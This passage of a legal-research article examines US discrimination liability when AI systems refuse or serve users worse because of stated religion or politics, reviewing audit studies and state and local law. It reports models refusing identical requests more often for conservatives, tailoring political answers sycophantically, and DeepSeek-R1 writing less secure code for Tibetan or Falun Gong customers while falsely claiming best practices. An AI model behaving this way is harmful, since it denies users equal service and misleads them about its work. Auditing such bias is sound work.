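# Liability for AI systems that treat users differently by religion or political belief

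## What unequal treatment by an AI system is, and what a legal claim must show

Discrimination law limits when employers, shops, landlords and many other businesses can turn people away or serve them badly because of who they are or what they believe. AI systems now do some of these businesses' work, such as answering questions, drafting letters, handling complaints and sorting job applications. A system may refuse a user, or give worse or different answers, because of the religion or politics the user has stated or the system has inferred. Whether anyone is liable depends mostly on statutes that legislators wrote with human staff in mind.

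Suppose a man tells a language model that he is Black, liberal, in his forties and finished secondary school. He then asks it to say, on a five-point scale, whether it favours American military assistance to Israel. Another man sends the same message with "liberal" changed to "conservative". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put questions of this form to a range of language models on ten political topics, also varying race, gender, age and education. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, refused 13.5% of the conservative profiles on the first attempt and 3.1% of the liberal ones, so in some pairs it answered only the liberal.

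The users were invented, and nobody lost a job or a loan because a chatbot would not rate a policy, but the set-up contains most of what a lawyer would look for. The word "conservative" is an identity signal, meaning anything in the model's input that indicates a user's or customer's religion or politics. In a paired-prompt test, a tester repeatedly sends requests that are identical except for the identity signal and compares the results.

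### How information about a user reaches a model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It has no information about a particular user beyond the text in its input, and the user writes only part of that text. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives the input as a sum:

I = S + M + q

Here q is the user's request, M is a set of stored memories from earlier conversations, S is the system prompt, and the plus sign means joining the texts. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the company running the product places before the conversation, and users usually can't see it. In a longer chat, the input also includes the earlier turns, so a passing mention of a mosque in the first message is still part of the input when the user asks for a cover letter in the tenth.

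*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT users had donated for research and found no explicit request behind 96% of them. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as religion unless the user asks, but 54% of the participants with stored memories had at least one entry containing what European data protection law calls special-category data, which includes religious and political beliefs, health and ethnicity. Health was the most common item, so the 54% figure does not show how many had their religion recorded. The labels also came from an AI model that agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

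Users cannot easily check what an AI system has stored about them. According to *FORGETMENOT* (2026), the memory page that users can see listed 39.8% of the test attributes for ChatGPT, 25.3% for Claude and none for Gemini or Copilot. Asking about one attribute at a time revealed more.

A user may also give the signal without meaning to. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users state a view on a single issue, such as abortion, and then ask the system to place them on a general political scale. On average, all six systems he tested placed them correctly. An older test, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), found that GPT-3.5's pattern of refusals correlated with how conservative a sports team's fans were (0.42), as if fandom were a proxy for party.

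How a user reveals a trait such as race can affect an AI system's response as much as the trait itself. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two open models refused more often when a user stated that he was Black, and almost never when the request was written in African American Vernacular English. The study covered race and nationality, so it does not show whether models also respond differently to stated and implied religion.

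### Refusals and post-training

A developer, the company that trains a model, starts by having it predict the next word across very large collections of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. In Timoneda's example, a model asked for the capital of France may well reply by asking for the capital of Germany. In the next stage, post-training, the developer teaches the model how to answer and what to refuse. First, it shows the model thousands of requests paired with good replies. Then people, or increasingly other models, rank several answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that ranked high.

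Refusals come largely from this stage. Developers have testers write requests meant to provoke harmful output, a practice known as red teaming, and build safeguards from what they find, as Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) describes. Developers also write rules. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave, and a since-revised edition (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to obey instructions except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer partial reply. Such documents have tended not to address how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Timoneda found no guidance on this in OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 or in Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness. Differences in how users are treated can also arise unintentionally. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*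 (2026) concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts the written rules.

Studies define refusal differently, and the definition can determine whether they find a difference in treatment. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts replies into compliance, refusal, and partial refusal, which does the task but adds a disclaimer or an ethical caution. Timoneda uses a broader definition, which also counts replies that present both sides of a question without taking one. In tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a first-attempt refusal rate of 5.4%, which varied little by ideology. But it often gave a general overview of the issue instead of the requested rating. In total, conservatives received replies without a usable rating 47% of the time, compared with 37% for liberals.

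### Four kinds of difference

Complaints about biased AI run together several things that a court may want to keep apart.

Differential refusal is a difference in how often a model declines the same request when only the identity signal changes, as in the Llama result above. Studies have found different groups favoured. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, assigning the user's politics at random, and asked each system directly whether abortion should be legal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a smaller model from the same company, Claude Haiku 5.5, refused conservatives more often than liberals (25.5% against 16.2%). These results do not contradict each other, because the models, questions and definitions of refusal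 all differed, but they do mean that a complaint has to name the model and the type of request.

The system may also give the person an answer that is less accurate, less complete or more condescending than another user would get. Haq and Saldías report on earlier work in which three models made more factual errors and were more often patronising when a short biography described the user as poorly educated, weak in English or foreign. The best-known evidence about beliefs, as opposed to these traits, concerns computer code from the Chinese model DeepSeek, which the next section discusses. Worse service is harder for a user to notice than refusal because a flawed answer can look like a sound one.

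Political tailoring is different again, because the model shifts the stance it expresses towards the user's apparent politics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever refused Timoneda's abortion question. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. People would disagree about whether either user was treated worse. Each received an answer closer to their own view, which some would call good service, while others would say that both were denied a straight answer. Neither user could detect the tailoring, since it shows only when conversations are compared.

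Finally, a system may refuse to produce a message no matter who asks for it. Google's Gemma 4, for example, declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers on abortion. The leading British case on the difference between refusing a message and refusing a person is *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018). In 2014 the Christian owners of a Belfast bakery cancelled and refunded a Mr Lee's order for a cake iced with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court ruled for the bakery. Lady Hale wrote that "the objection was to the message, not the messenger", since the bakery would have sold Lee a different cake and would have refused this one to a heterosexual customer.

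That line is clear for a request that people of any persuasion might make, but it blurs when nearly everyone who wants the message shares the belief. The UK Supreme Court recalled an older case in which a council gave free swimming to people over the state pension age. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so the rule treated people differently by sex. The court considered that support for gay marriage was not a proxy for sexual orientation in this way, because people of all orientations support it. Lady Hale was less sure about political opinion, and accepted that the man's opinion and his message were arguably inseparable. A model that declined all help with planning a Ramadan fast would raise the same difficulty, because its rule would mention only a topic but nearly everyone it turned away would be Muslim.

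Unequal treatment is different from a model's general political slant, which is its average political position. A model that gives every user the same left-leaning answer on taxation has a slant but treats users equally. A model can also treat users differently without having a slant on average. Timoneda points out that a system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each group wants to hear could all have the same average score, exactly at the centre, so an audit that reports only the average cannot distinguish them.

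Some cases involving religion fall between slant about a topic and unequal treatment of a user. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) found that, across 20 models, the odds of a model encouraging someone to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses were 58% higher than for the Catholic Church. This slant is about religions, but a person who asks whether to leave a faith has usually just disclosed it, so the slant also affects an identifiable believer.

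### What a claimant has to show

One of the two main forms of discrimination claim is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait (a characteristic on which a given law forbids discrimination). European and UK law call roughly the same thing direct discrimination. An example would be a chatbot that declined a Muslim's request but granted an identical one from a Christian because of the faith each had mentioned.

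Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The rough equivalent in Europe and the UK is indirect discrimination. If a filter blocked every message containing an Arabic phrase, regardless of who wrote it, and most of the blocked messages came from Muslims, the complaint would be one of disparate impact.

Either way, the claimant must prove every element of the claim and loses if any one is missing. The Belfast case illustrates each element under Northern Irish law.

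1. The trait must be protected. Northern Ireland protects political opinion as well as religious belief, and its courts take a political opinion to be one about government or public policy, with no need for a party. Many other places protect religion and leave politics out.
2. The law must cover the service. The Northern Irish rule reaches anyone who provides goods, facilities or services to the public, "for payment or not". American statutes often ask instead whether a business is a public accommodation, one open to the public that the law obliges to serve people equally.
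3. There must be worse treatment, and that takes a comparison. The trial judge compared Lee with a customer who wanted a cake in favour of heterosexual marriage. The bakery replied that the proper comparison was with a different person who wanted the same cake, and the UK Supreme Court counted this among its "powerful points". A paired-prompt test makes the bakery's kind of comparison, thousands of times over.
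4. The belief must have caused the treatment, or else a neutral practice must have had an unequal effect without enough justification. Some American laws require a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would have been different. In UK law the discriminator's motive is irrelevant, so hostility is not part of the test. By the time *Ashers* reached the top court both sides agreed that it was direct discrimination or nothing.
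5. No defence may apply. The bakery relied on its owners' freedom of religion and expression, and the court declined to read the statute so as to force a business to express a message it rejected. AI companies in the United States can be expected to invoke free speech and the immunity that federal law gives to online platforms.
6. A court must have something to award. Lee's damages in the county court, before he lost on appeal, were an agreed £500.

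### The possible defendants

A claim could name the developer, the company that trained the model, or the deployer, the company that uses it with customers, applicants or staff. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT to the public. (Its own documents use "developer" for the outside firms that build products on its models, which are often deployers in the sense used here.) A bank that runs a help desk on a licensed model is only a deployer. The bank writes the system prompt, decides which customer records go into it and may add its own filters, while the developer made the choices in post-training.

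If that help desk refuses to help a customer whose file shows donations to a church, the cause might be either company's choices or the combination of the two. The split is sharper for models such as Gemma or DeepSeek, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Timoneda observes that these developers cannot fully control what others build. Stanford HAI, writing about harmful speech rather than discrimination, expected a developer to argue that someone else's prompting or retraining had broken the causal link to the harm. It expected that courts would have to work through low-level technical detail to decide. The claimant starts that argument at a disadvantage, because developers disclose only part of how they shape a system, and an outsider who sees a refusal usually cannot tell whether it came from post-training, the system prompt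 or a filter.

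## How models come to treat users differently, and what tests have measured

Several causes can lead a model to answer one user and refuse another who sent the same request, and a single refusal can have more than one cause. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, point out that researchers usually lack the training data and intermediate versions of a model that they would need to trace a difference to the stage that produced it. Most explanations are therefore inferences from how finished models behave.

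### Associations and safety training

A model trained to predict text learns which words tend to appear together. An identity signal in the input therefore shifts the probability of every word that follows, including words with no logical connection to faith. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* recounts a 2021 finding that 66% of GPT-3's continuations of text about Muslims mentioned terrorism, assault or other violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. Further training removed much of the overt language, but common Muslim names could still trigger the association.

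Such associations vary between models and are not always hostile. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Llama and Mixtral linked credit fraud to Islam in about 32% of responses and to Christianity in about 5%. Gemini linked it to Islam less often than to Christianity (2% and 9%). Gemini and Mixtral also linked food volunteering to Islam more often than to Christianity.

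Safety training can teach a model to associate a religious group's name with refusal. Suppose a developer's refusal examples include many hateful requests about Jews and Muslims but hardly any about Taoists. The examples don't mark what made each request unacceptable, so the model may learn the group's name as part of the pattern. It would then be slightly more likely to refuse a harmless message that mentions Jews or Muslims.

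Some evidence fits this account. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B with requests for toxic content about ten religious groups. All three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Refusal rates for Christians and atheists were also among the lowest. Developers may have intended these differences, since some groups attract far more abuse than others. The results don't show that the models are also more cautious with harmless requests about those groups.

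Vijjini and colleagues came closer to isolating a stage of training. They gave small open models general-knowledge questions while telling the model who the user was, and measured how much accuracy depended on the user:

PB = √( average over users u of (f(u) − μ)² )

Here f(u) is the model's score when user u is asking and μ is the mean score across all users, so PB (for "personalization bias") is the standard deviation of the scores. A model that served everyone equally well would have a PB of zero. PB rose most during instruction tuning, when a model learns from examples of good replies. It went from 1.13 to 1.25 in one model and from 1.54 to 2.21 in another. Preference tuning, in which the model learns from rankings of answers, then lowered it slightly. Vijjini and colleagues treat this result cautiously because an untuned model does badly for everybody, which leaves less room for its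 scores to vary.

### Training that rewards agreement

The people who rank a model's answers during post-training tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so over many rounds the model becomes more likely to agree with whoever is asking. Researchers call this sycophancy. A user who mentions that he is a Republican gives the model a good clue about which answers he would agree with.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how models' answers change when users state their politics. They asked six models the 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most, changing only how the user described himself. When he said nothing about himself, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your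 view on the following question", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When he said he was a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. On the study's main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the lopsidedness more likely arises because the models already treat an anonymous user as left-wing than because they react specially to conservatives. When they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, without stating the user's politics, the models chose the option in 75% of cases that Democrats favour. The models whose default answers leaned furthest left also moved furthest right for a Republican, which would be unlikely if they had a fixed ideology that made them resist conservative prompts.

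A paired-prompt test that compared a conservative user only with a user who stated no politics would show a large difference. Much of it would come from the model's guess about the anonymous user, but the tester might conclude that the model singles conservatives out. Comparing a conservative with a liberal avoids this problem, and adding a neutral user shows which of the two the model treats unusually.

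Sycophancy explains political tailoring better than it explains refusals. A refusal agrees with nobody.

### Memory

An AI system with memory extracts notes from a user's conversations, and these notes can carry a trait mentioned in one chat into others where it is irrelevant. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) instructs a model to find the user's "key personality" in a dialogue and merge it with earlier notes, in no more than 20 sentences. Such a summary could easily keep a religion the user mentioned once but omit why they mentioned it.

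*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that losing context in this way makes models more sycophantic. The study tested three memory systems with five families of models, using simulated users who expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. Rates of sycophancy were up to 40% higher with a memory system than when the model had the earlier conversation in its context. The main cause seemed to be the extraction step, which kept the user's mistaken statement and discarded the correction.

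The effect can also carry over from one subject to another. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that write their own profile of the user, and reports that a note about one domain raised the failure rate in a different domain by about twenty points. *PersistBench* (2026) includes political stance and identity cues among the stored items that can distort an answer that should be the same for everyone. Neither figure above is about religion or party, so the studies show how such traits could affect later answers, but not how often they do.

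Memory also makes complaints harder to investigate. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), OpenAI's help pages did not explain how ChatGPT selected what to carry over from past chats or how it combined several memories. Two testers who sent the same prompt could be running different tests, because ChatGPT could also be drawing on their different chat histories.

### State content rules and the DeepSeek study

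A government can also require a model to handle some subjects differently. China's interim measures on generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. Developers must implement such rules by filtering the model's output or by training it on what to say and what to avoid. The model may then respond worse to requests that mention names the state considers sensitive, even when those requests have nothing to do with politics.

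In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike looked for such a penalty in code written by DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version itself so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They varied the system prompt, which told the model that it was a coding assistant and sometimes whom the code was for, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 versions of this description, none of which had any bearing on how to write the code. They gave each model every task five times with every version, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

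A second language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its scoring, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen replies by hand. The second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no trigger words in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50%, though it works out to 43%. Each description produced 250 replies, so the Tibetan customer got about 20 more vulnerable programs than the baseline rate would have given. Mentioning Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that the Chinese government suppresses), Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) or Tibet led to significantly less secure code.

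In one case, the model was asked for PHP code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote secret values directly into the program, handled customers' data insecurely and produced code that was not valid PHP, yet it assured the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. When the same request left out the Tibetan institution, the model wrote secure, working code.

DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and CrowdStrike could read that reasoning. It sometimes contained remarks such as "Falun Gong is a sensitive group", followed by a detailed plan for the task, often with snippets of code. The model then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike was running the model without external filters, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

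CrowdStrike had no inside knowledge of the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code for certain people. It guessed that training for political compliance had also taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, where narrow training in one kind of behaviour produces bad behaviour elsewhere.

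The study's 45% refusal rate is hard to dismiss, but the code result is less certain. CrowdStrike's headline figure is a rise of "up to 50%", so the Tibetan figure appears to be the largest of 121 noisy results, and the largest of that many will usually overstate the true effect. If the judge's errors were spread evenly, they would tend to hide a real difference. But the judge was itself a language model, and the same names may have affected its judgments wherever they appeared in the code.

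The study is also limited as evidence of religious discrimination. The triggers described the customer for whom the code was written, not the person typing the request. They mixed a belief (Falun Gong), an ethnic group (the Uyghurs) and places (Tibet and Taiwan), and also included the Islamic State, a terrorist organisation that a developer might well want its model to refuse. No church, mosque or temple appeared among the customers, so the study doesn't show how R1 would have treated an ordinary religious organisation. The situation it tested is realistic, though, because a software firm might well put a sentence about its client in a system prompt without suspecting that it affected the code.

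### POLI-SHIFT: what happens when users state their politics

The broadest recent test of how models respond to users' politics is POLI-SHIFT, the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues that was the source of the Llama example at the start. Its questions come mainly from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, on subjects such as abortion, immigration, Gaza and gun control. The researchers used 2,700 short biographies, including the one in the Llama example, to cover every combination of ideology and the four other attributes, which did not include religion. This let them estimate the effect of ideology with the other attributes held constant.

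Every model with enough usable data shifted its answers towards the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.83 points for Cohere's Command A to 1.48 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B among the open models. The gap was smaller for the closed models, at 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education affected the models' stance much less.

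A user's vocabulary also affected the answers, even when the prompt included no biography. The researchers asked the same questions in each side's language, writing "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The seven open models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and the three closed models in 4.2%. The wording may slightly change the question as well as hint at who is asking, so some of the switching may not be a response to the user.

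Refusals followed a different pattern. Most of the open models refused fewer than 1% of the prompts with biographies. The table gives first-attempt refusal rates for the five models that refused more often, including an older Llama model that the researchers kept for comparison.

| Model | All users | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
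| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | under 5 points between groups | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | under 5 points between groups | | |

Three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, but they differed in how they treated neutral users. Llama 3.1 treated neutral users almost exactly like conservatives and refused liberals less often. Haiku refused neutral users least, so stating any politics raised the chance of a refusal, and stating conservative politics raised it more. Llama 4 Scout refused neutral users more often than liberals but less often than conservatives.

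For GPT-6 Luna and Gemini, the last two models in the table, refusal rates differed by no more than five points between groups on any attribute. GPT-6 Luna appears to treat users evenly, at least on this measure. Gemini's low refusal rate is weak evidence of even treatment, because Gemini more often replied to conservatives without giving a rating.

Refusal rates also varied widely by topic, so a different choice of topics would have produced different overall averages. Haiku refused 72% of the abortion questions but only 4.5% of those on Gaza, while the Llama models refused most on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine. But both Llama models refused conservatives more than liberals on every topic, so the direction of their gap doesn't depend on the mix of topics.

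Chance explains little of the Scout result. The researchers sent each failed prompt up to five more times, and about 7% of Scout's biography prompts still had no usable rating, close to the 7.8% it had refused at first. For Haiku, about 12% were still missing. Missing ratings on that scale could distort the stance figures, since the remaining answers may not be typical, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only questions that a model had answered for both the liberal and the conservative version of a user. Haiku's difference between liberal and conservative users fell from 0.61 points to 0.58. The researchers left Gemini out of the stance analysis because 41% of its biography prompts never yielded a rating.

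The larger limits come from the task. Every user with a biography asked for a number from one to five on a contested political question. This is an unusual request, and a developer might reasonably train a model to decline it. A model that won't rate abortion policy for a conservative may still write his cover letter. The biographies were blunt, the exchanges lasted one turn, and the tests didn't use memory. None of the three closed models is its maker's strongest, and they ran with reasoning switched off. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also say that their design cannot identify which part of training produced the differences.

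### Why so little is known about users' religion

No published test appears to have kept a request fixed, varied the user's stated faith, and counted refusals across a range of current models, as POLI-SHIFT did for politics. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a survey of the field from the same year which concluded that researchers have studied religious bias less than other kinds. Recent audits of how models treat users have mostly examined other traits. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varied age, gender and nationality. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) varied race and gender in requests for health, salary and legal advice. Its warning that results can depend on which demographic cues a test uses would apply to religion too.

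Much has been written about religion in language models, but most of it doesn't measure whether models treat users differently by religion. Vijjini and colleagues distinguish bias about a group, bias when a model plays a member of the group, and bias towards a user who belongs to it. A model that refuses to write jokes about Muslims but agrees to write them about Taoists has a bias about a group. It will refuse the joke about Muslims whoever asks for it, much as the Belfast bakery would have refused the cake to any customer. Many Muslims would be glad that it refuses.

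Role-play is also a poor guide to how a model treats users. If a tester tells a model to talk like a Muslim and it produces a caricature, the test has exposed the model's associations, but the person asking might have any religion or none. A careless test of how a model treats Hindu users could instead measure how it impersonates a Hindu. Vijjini and colleagues found that models given only "I am" and an identity took the description as their own in 76.9% of checks. Putting "You are a helpful assistant" in front of it reduced the figure to zero.

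Their 2024 study, which used the better prompt, did test users' religion. It covered 31 identities, including five on religion and three on American party politics, and found that accuracy and refusals varied with the user's identity in every model tested. In one example, a model calculated the profit from renovating and reselling a house, but when the prompt identified the user as Muslim, its response called flipping houses illegal and unethical and did not give the answer. The models are now long out of date, so these results don't describe what users meet today.

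Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, took scenarios from Chinese and American court judgments and had fictional users ask models for help with the crime or with excuses for it. GPT-4o withheld unlawful help from religious users more often than from non-religious ones in both countries' scenarios, as did DeepSeek-R1 in the Chinese scenarios and OpenAI's o3-mini in the American ones. The differences were small, roughly three to five percentage points.

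It is hard to call the religious users worse off, because nobody is entitled to help with smuggling. But the difference appears to come from a stereotype. Wang and colleagues found signs in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning that the model associated having no religion with less moral behaviour. Across all kinds of users, it gave illicit help more readily to groups that it portrayed in its reasoning as less warm or less competent. Such stereotypes could also affect lawful requests, which the study did not test.

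Other experiments state someone's religion but do not measure refusals. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write financial advice from an adviser to a client, each described as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion. Only 12% to 18% of the 432 replies were free of what the researchers counted as religious bias, and even non-religious clients often got appeals to the adviser's faith. The study measured tone and religious language, not whether the financial recommendation changed, and a prompt that states two people's religions encourages the model to mention religion.

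*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* tests models with something close to an ordinary conversation, in which each simulated user names a lifelong religion and says he feels drawn to another. This means that the question changes along with the user. There may be good reasons to answer a Catholic thinking of becoming a Buddhist differently from a Buddhist thinking of becoming a Catholic, because some religions do not seek converts and some make leaving difficult. The study scored how encouraging each answer was, and it can't separate the model's treatment of the user from its treatment of the proposed conversion.

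Medical tests keep the question fixed, but they usually vary a patient's religion rather than the user's. In *Calibrated?* (2026), Testoni and Calixto added a sentence to 2,364 exam questions, stating that the patient was Catholic, Muslim or atheist, and measured how the accuracy of nine models changed. Most scores fell slightly, and few of the drops were statistically significant. GPT-5.1, the strongest model tested, scored 89.2% without the sentence and lost 0.6 to 0.9 points with it. The largest loss for a Muslim patient was 2.4 points, in a small biomedical model. Losses were larger for patients described as homosexual, up to 7.2 points, so the method could detect a difference. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o was less accurate at predicting drug side effects for religious personas, and for highly educated ones.

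These tests are the relevant ones for a deployer such as a hospital, where staff would type the question and the patient would suffer from any error. They don't support the idea that models routinely make gross mistakes about religious patients, and they don't measure whether a model would refuse to help one.

Even a test that varied religion might miss refusals because of how researchers process their data. Standard tools for scoring bias look at the content of answers, so researchers often discard refusals before scoring. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a comparison by nationality in which Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts in the North Korean version and 20 of 60 in the American version. The standard procedure deleted all 63 refusals before scoring.

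## Which beliefs United States law protects

The clearest test results so far concern users' politics, not their religion. The main federal civil rights statutes, however, cover religion but not political belief. Some states, territories and cities do protect political belief, though the wording of their laws varies.

### The federal lists

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles everyone to equal service in hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places, without discrimination "on the ground of race, color, religion, or national origin" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *United States Code*, 2023). Title VII, which covers employment, adds sex. The Fair Housing Act covers those five grounds plus familial status and disability, according to *Housing Discrimination Under the Fair Housing Act*, a guide from the federal housing department (HUD). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act,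 which covers lending, protects the same five plus marital status, age and income from public assistance, according to the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page.

All four lists include religion but not politics. Congress wrote them as closed lists, so a court cannot add politics on the ground that it resembles religion. If a lender's chatbot gave an applicant worse help after he mentioned his mosque, that could violate the credit statute. If it did the same after he mentioned that he belonged to the Republican Party, he would have no claim under that statute unless he could show that party membership was a proxy for a listed trait.

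Most states have their own laws on public accommodations, which usually cover religion too. But Justia's *Public Accommodations Laws*, a survey of the states, lists disability as the only protected trait in the statutes of Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi. In those states, a customer turned away because of his faith has to rely on federal law, which covers fewer kinds of business than many state laws do.

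Several states use the word "creed" in their statutes. Courts in New York (1941), New Jersey (1971), Wisconsin (1977), Washington (1980) and Minnesota (1993) have all limited it to religious belief rather than political belief. This reading makes most sense in Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland, New Hampshire and New Jersey, which list creed but not religion, because otherwise their statutes would not protect religion at all. It is less obvious in Minnesota, whose statute lists both. A claimant could argue that "creed" must add something to "religion", but courts have not accepted that it adds politics. Seattle's lawmakers evidently didn't rely on "creed" to cover politics either, since the city lists creed, religion and political ideology separately.

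### Where state and local law protects politics

The law professor Volokh collected the American bans on political discrimination by businesses as of 2021 in *Bans on Political Discrimination in Places of Public Accommodation and Housing*. He found them in several large cities and counties, some territories, and perhaps all of California and Montana. Their definitions of politics vary widely.

Washington, D.C. has one of the narrowest definitions of political affiliation. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* still defines it as "the state of belonging to or endorsing any political party". In *Blodgett v. University Club* (2007), D.C.'s highest court held that the law did not protect a man whose club had expelled him for his general political beliefs. A chatbot user who says he is a Republican therefore has a protected trait in D.C., but one who calls himself a conservative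 may not. The POLI-SHIFT biographies did not name a party, so even Llama 4 Scout's higher refusal rate for conservatives would not directly prove a breach of the D.C. law.

The D.C. ban, in the 2024 text on FindLaw, applies to a person's "actual or perceived" political affiliation and to acts done "wholly or partially" for a discriminatory reason. If a model guessed from a user's remark about gun control that he was a Republican, and gave him worse service because of it, the law could protect him even if the guess was wrong. The D.C. Office of Human Rights' *Protected Traits by Enforcement Area* (2024) lists political affiliation as a protected trait in schools, jobs, housing and public accommodations. The D.C. Council's definition of a public accommodation now includes businesses with no physical location.

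Fort Lauderdale and surrounding Broward County, Florida, also protect only party membership. A resident of a Broward condominium complained that it had banned political events from its clubhouse. County investigators concluded that a ban on all political activity did not discriminate by political affiliation. A model that declined political questions from all users would be in much the same position.

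Miami Beach law protects people who support, oppose or donate to any person or group that backs candidates or lobbies officials, as well as members of such groups. Someone who donates to an abortion-rights lobbying group would qualify even if they didn't belong to a party.

The Virgin Islands, Shreveport in Louisiana, Orange County in North Carolina and Wayne County in Michigan, which includes Detroit, ban discrimination by "political affiliation" without defining the term. Courts interpreting the same phrase in laws on government jobs have taken it to include "beliefs and commitments" as well as party loyalty. If they read the local laws on businesses the same way, "political affiliation" would protect a self-described conservative in Detroit but not in Washington.

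Some other places have more explicit laws. Lansing, also in Michigan, protects political "belief" as well as "affiliation". Puerto Rico protects "political ideas" and makes discrimination a minor crime as well as grounds for a lawsuit. Three Maryland counties with more than 20% of the state's people protect opinions about government. Ann Arbor and Madison protect both these and opinions on the social and economic structure of society. Champaign and Urbana, in Illinois, protect "activities of a political nature", which Volokh thinks would include wearing a political hat or T-shirt in a shop.

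Montana is harder to classify. Its constitution forbids any "person, firm, corporation, or institution" to discriminate in civil rights on account of "political or religious ideas", and a separate statute defines civil rights to include full use of public accommodations. Together, they appear to ban political discrimination by businesses. But according to Justia, the state's main public accommodations statute omits politics, though it protects religion, creed and vaccination status. A company could argue that legislators who listed vaccination status would also have listed politics if they had meant to cover it. The constitution ranks above the statute, however, so the omission does not settle the question.

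Two states give partial protection. South Carolina bars landlords from evicting tenants over their political opinions and has a similar rule for employment, but none for shops and restaurants. Minnesota bars businesses from turning people away solely for riding a motorcycle or wearing clothes that display an organisation's name. In 2013 a jury awarded $5,600 to people a café had turned away on those grounds. A text chatbot probably could not break the Minnesota law.

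### Seattle's broader rule

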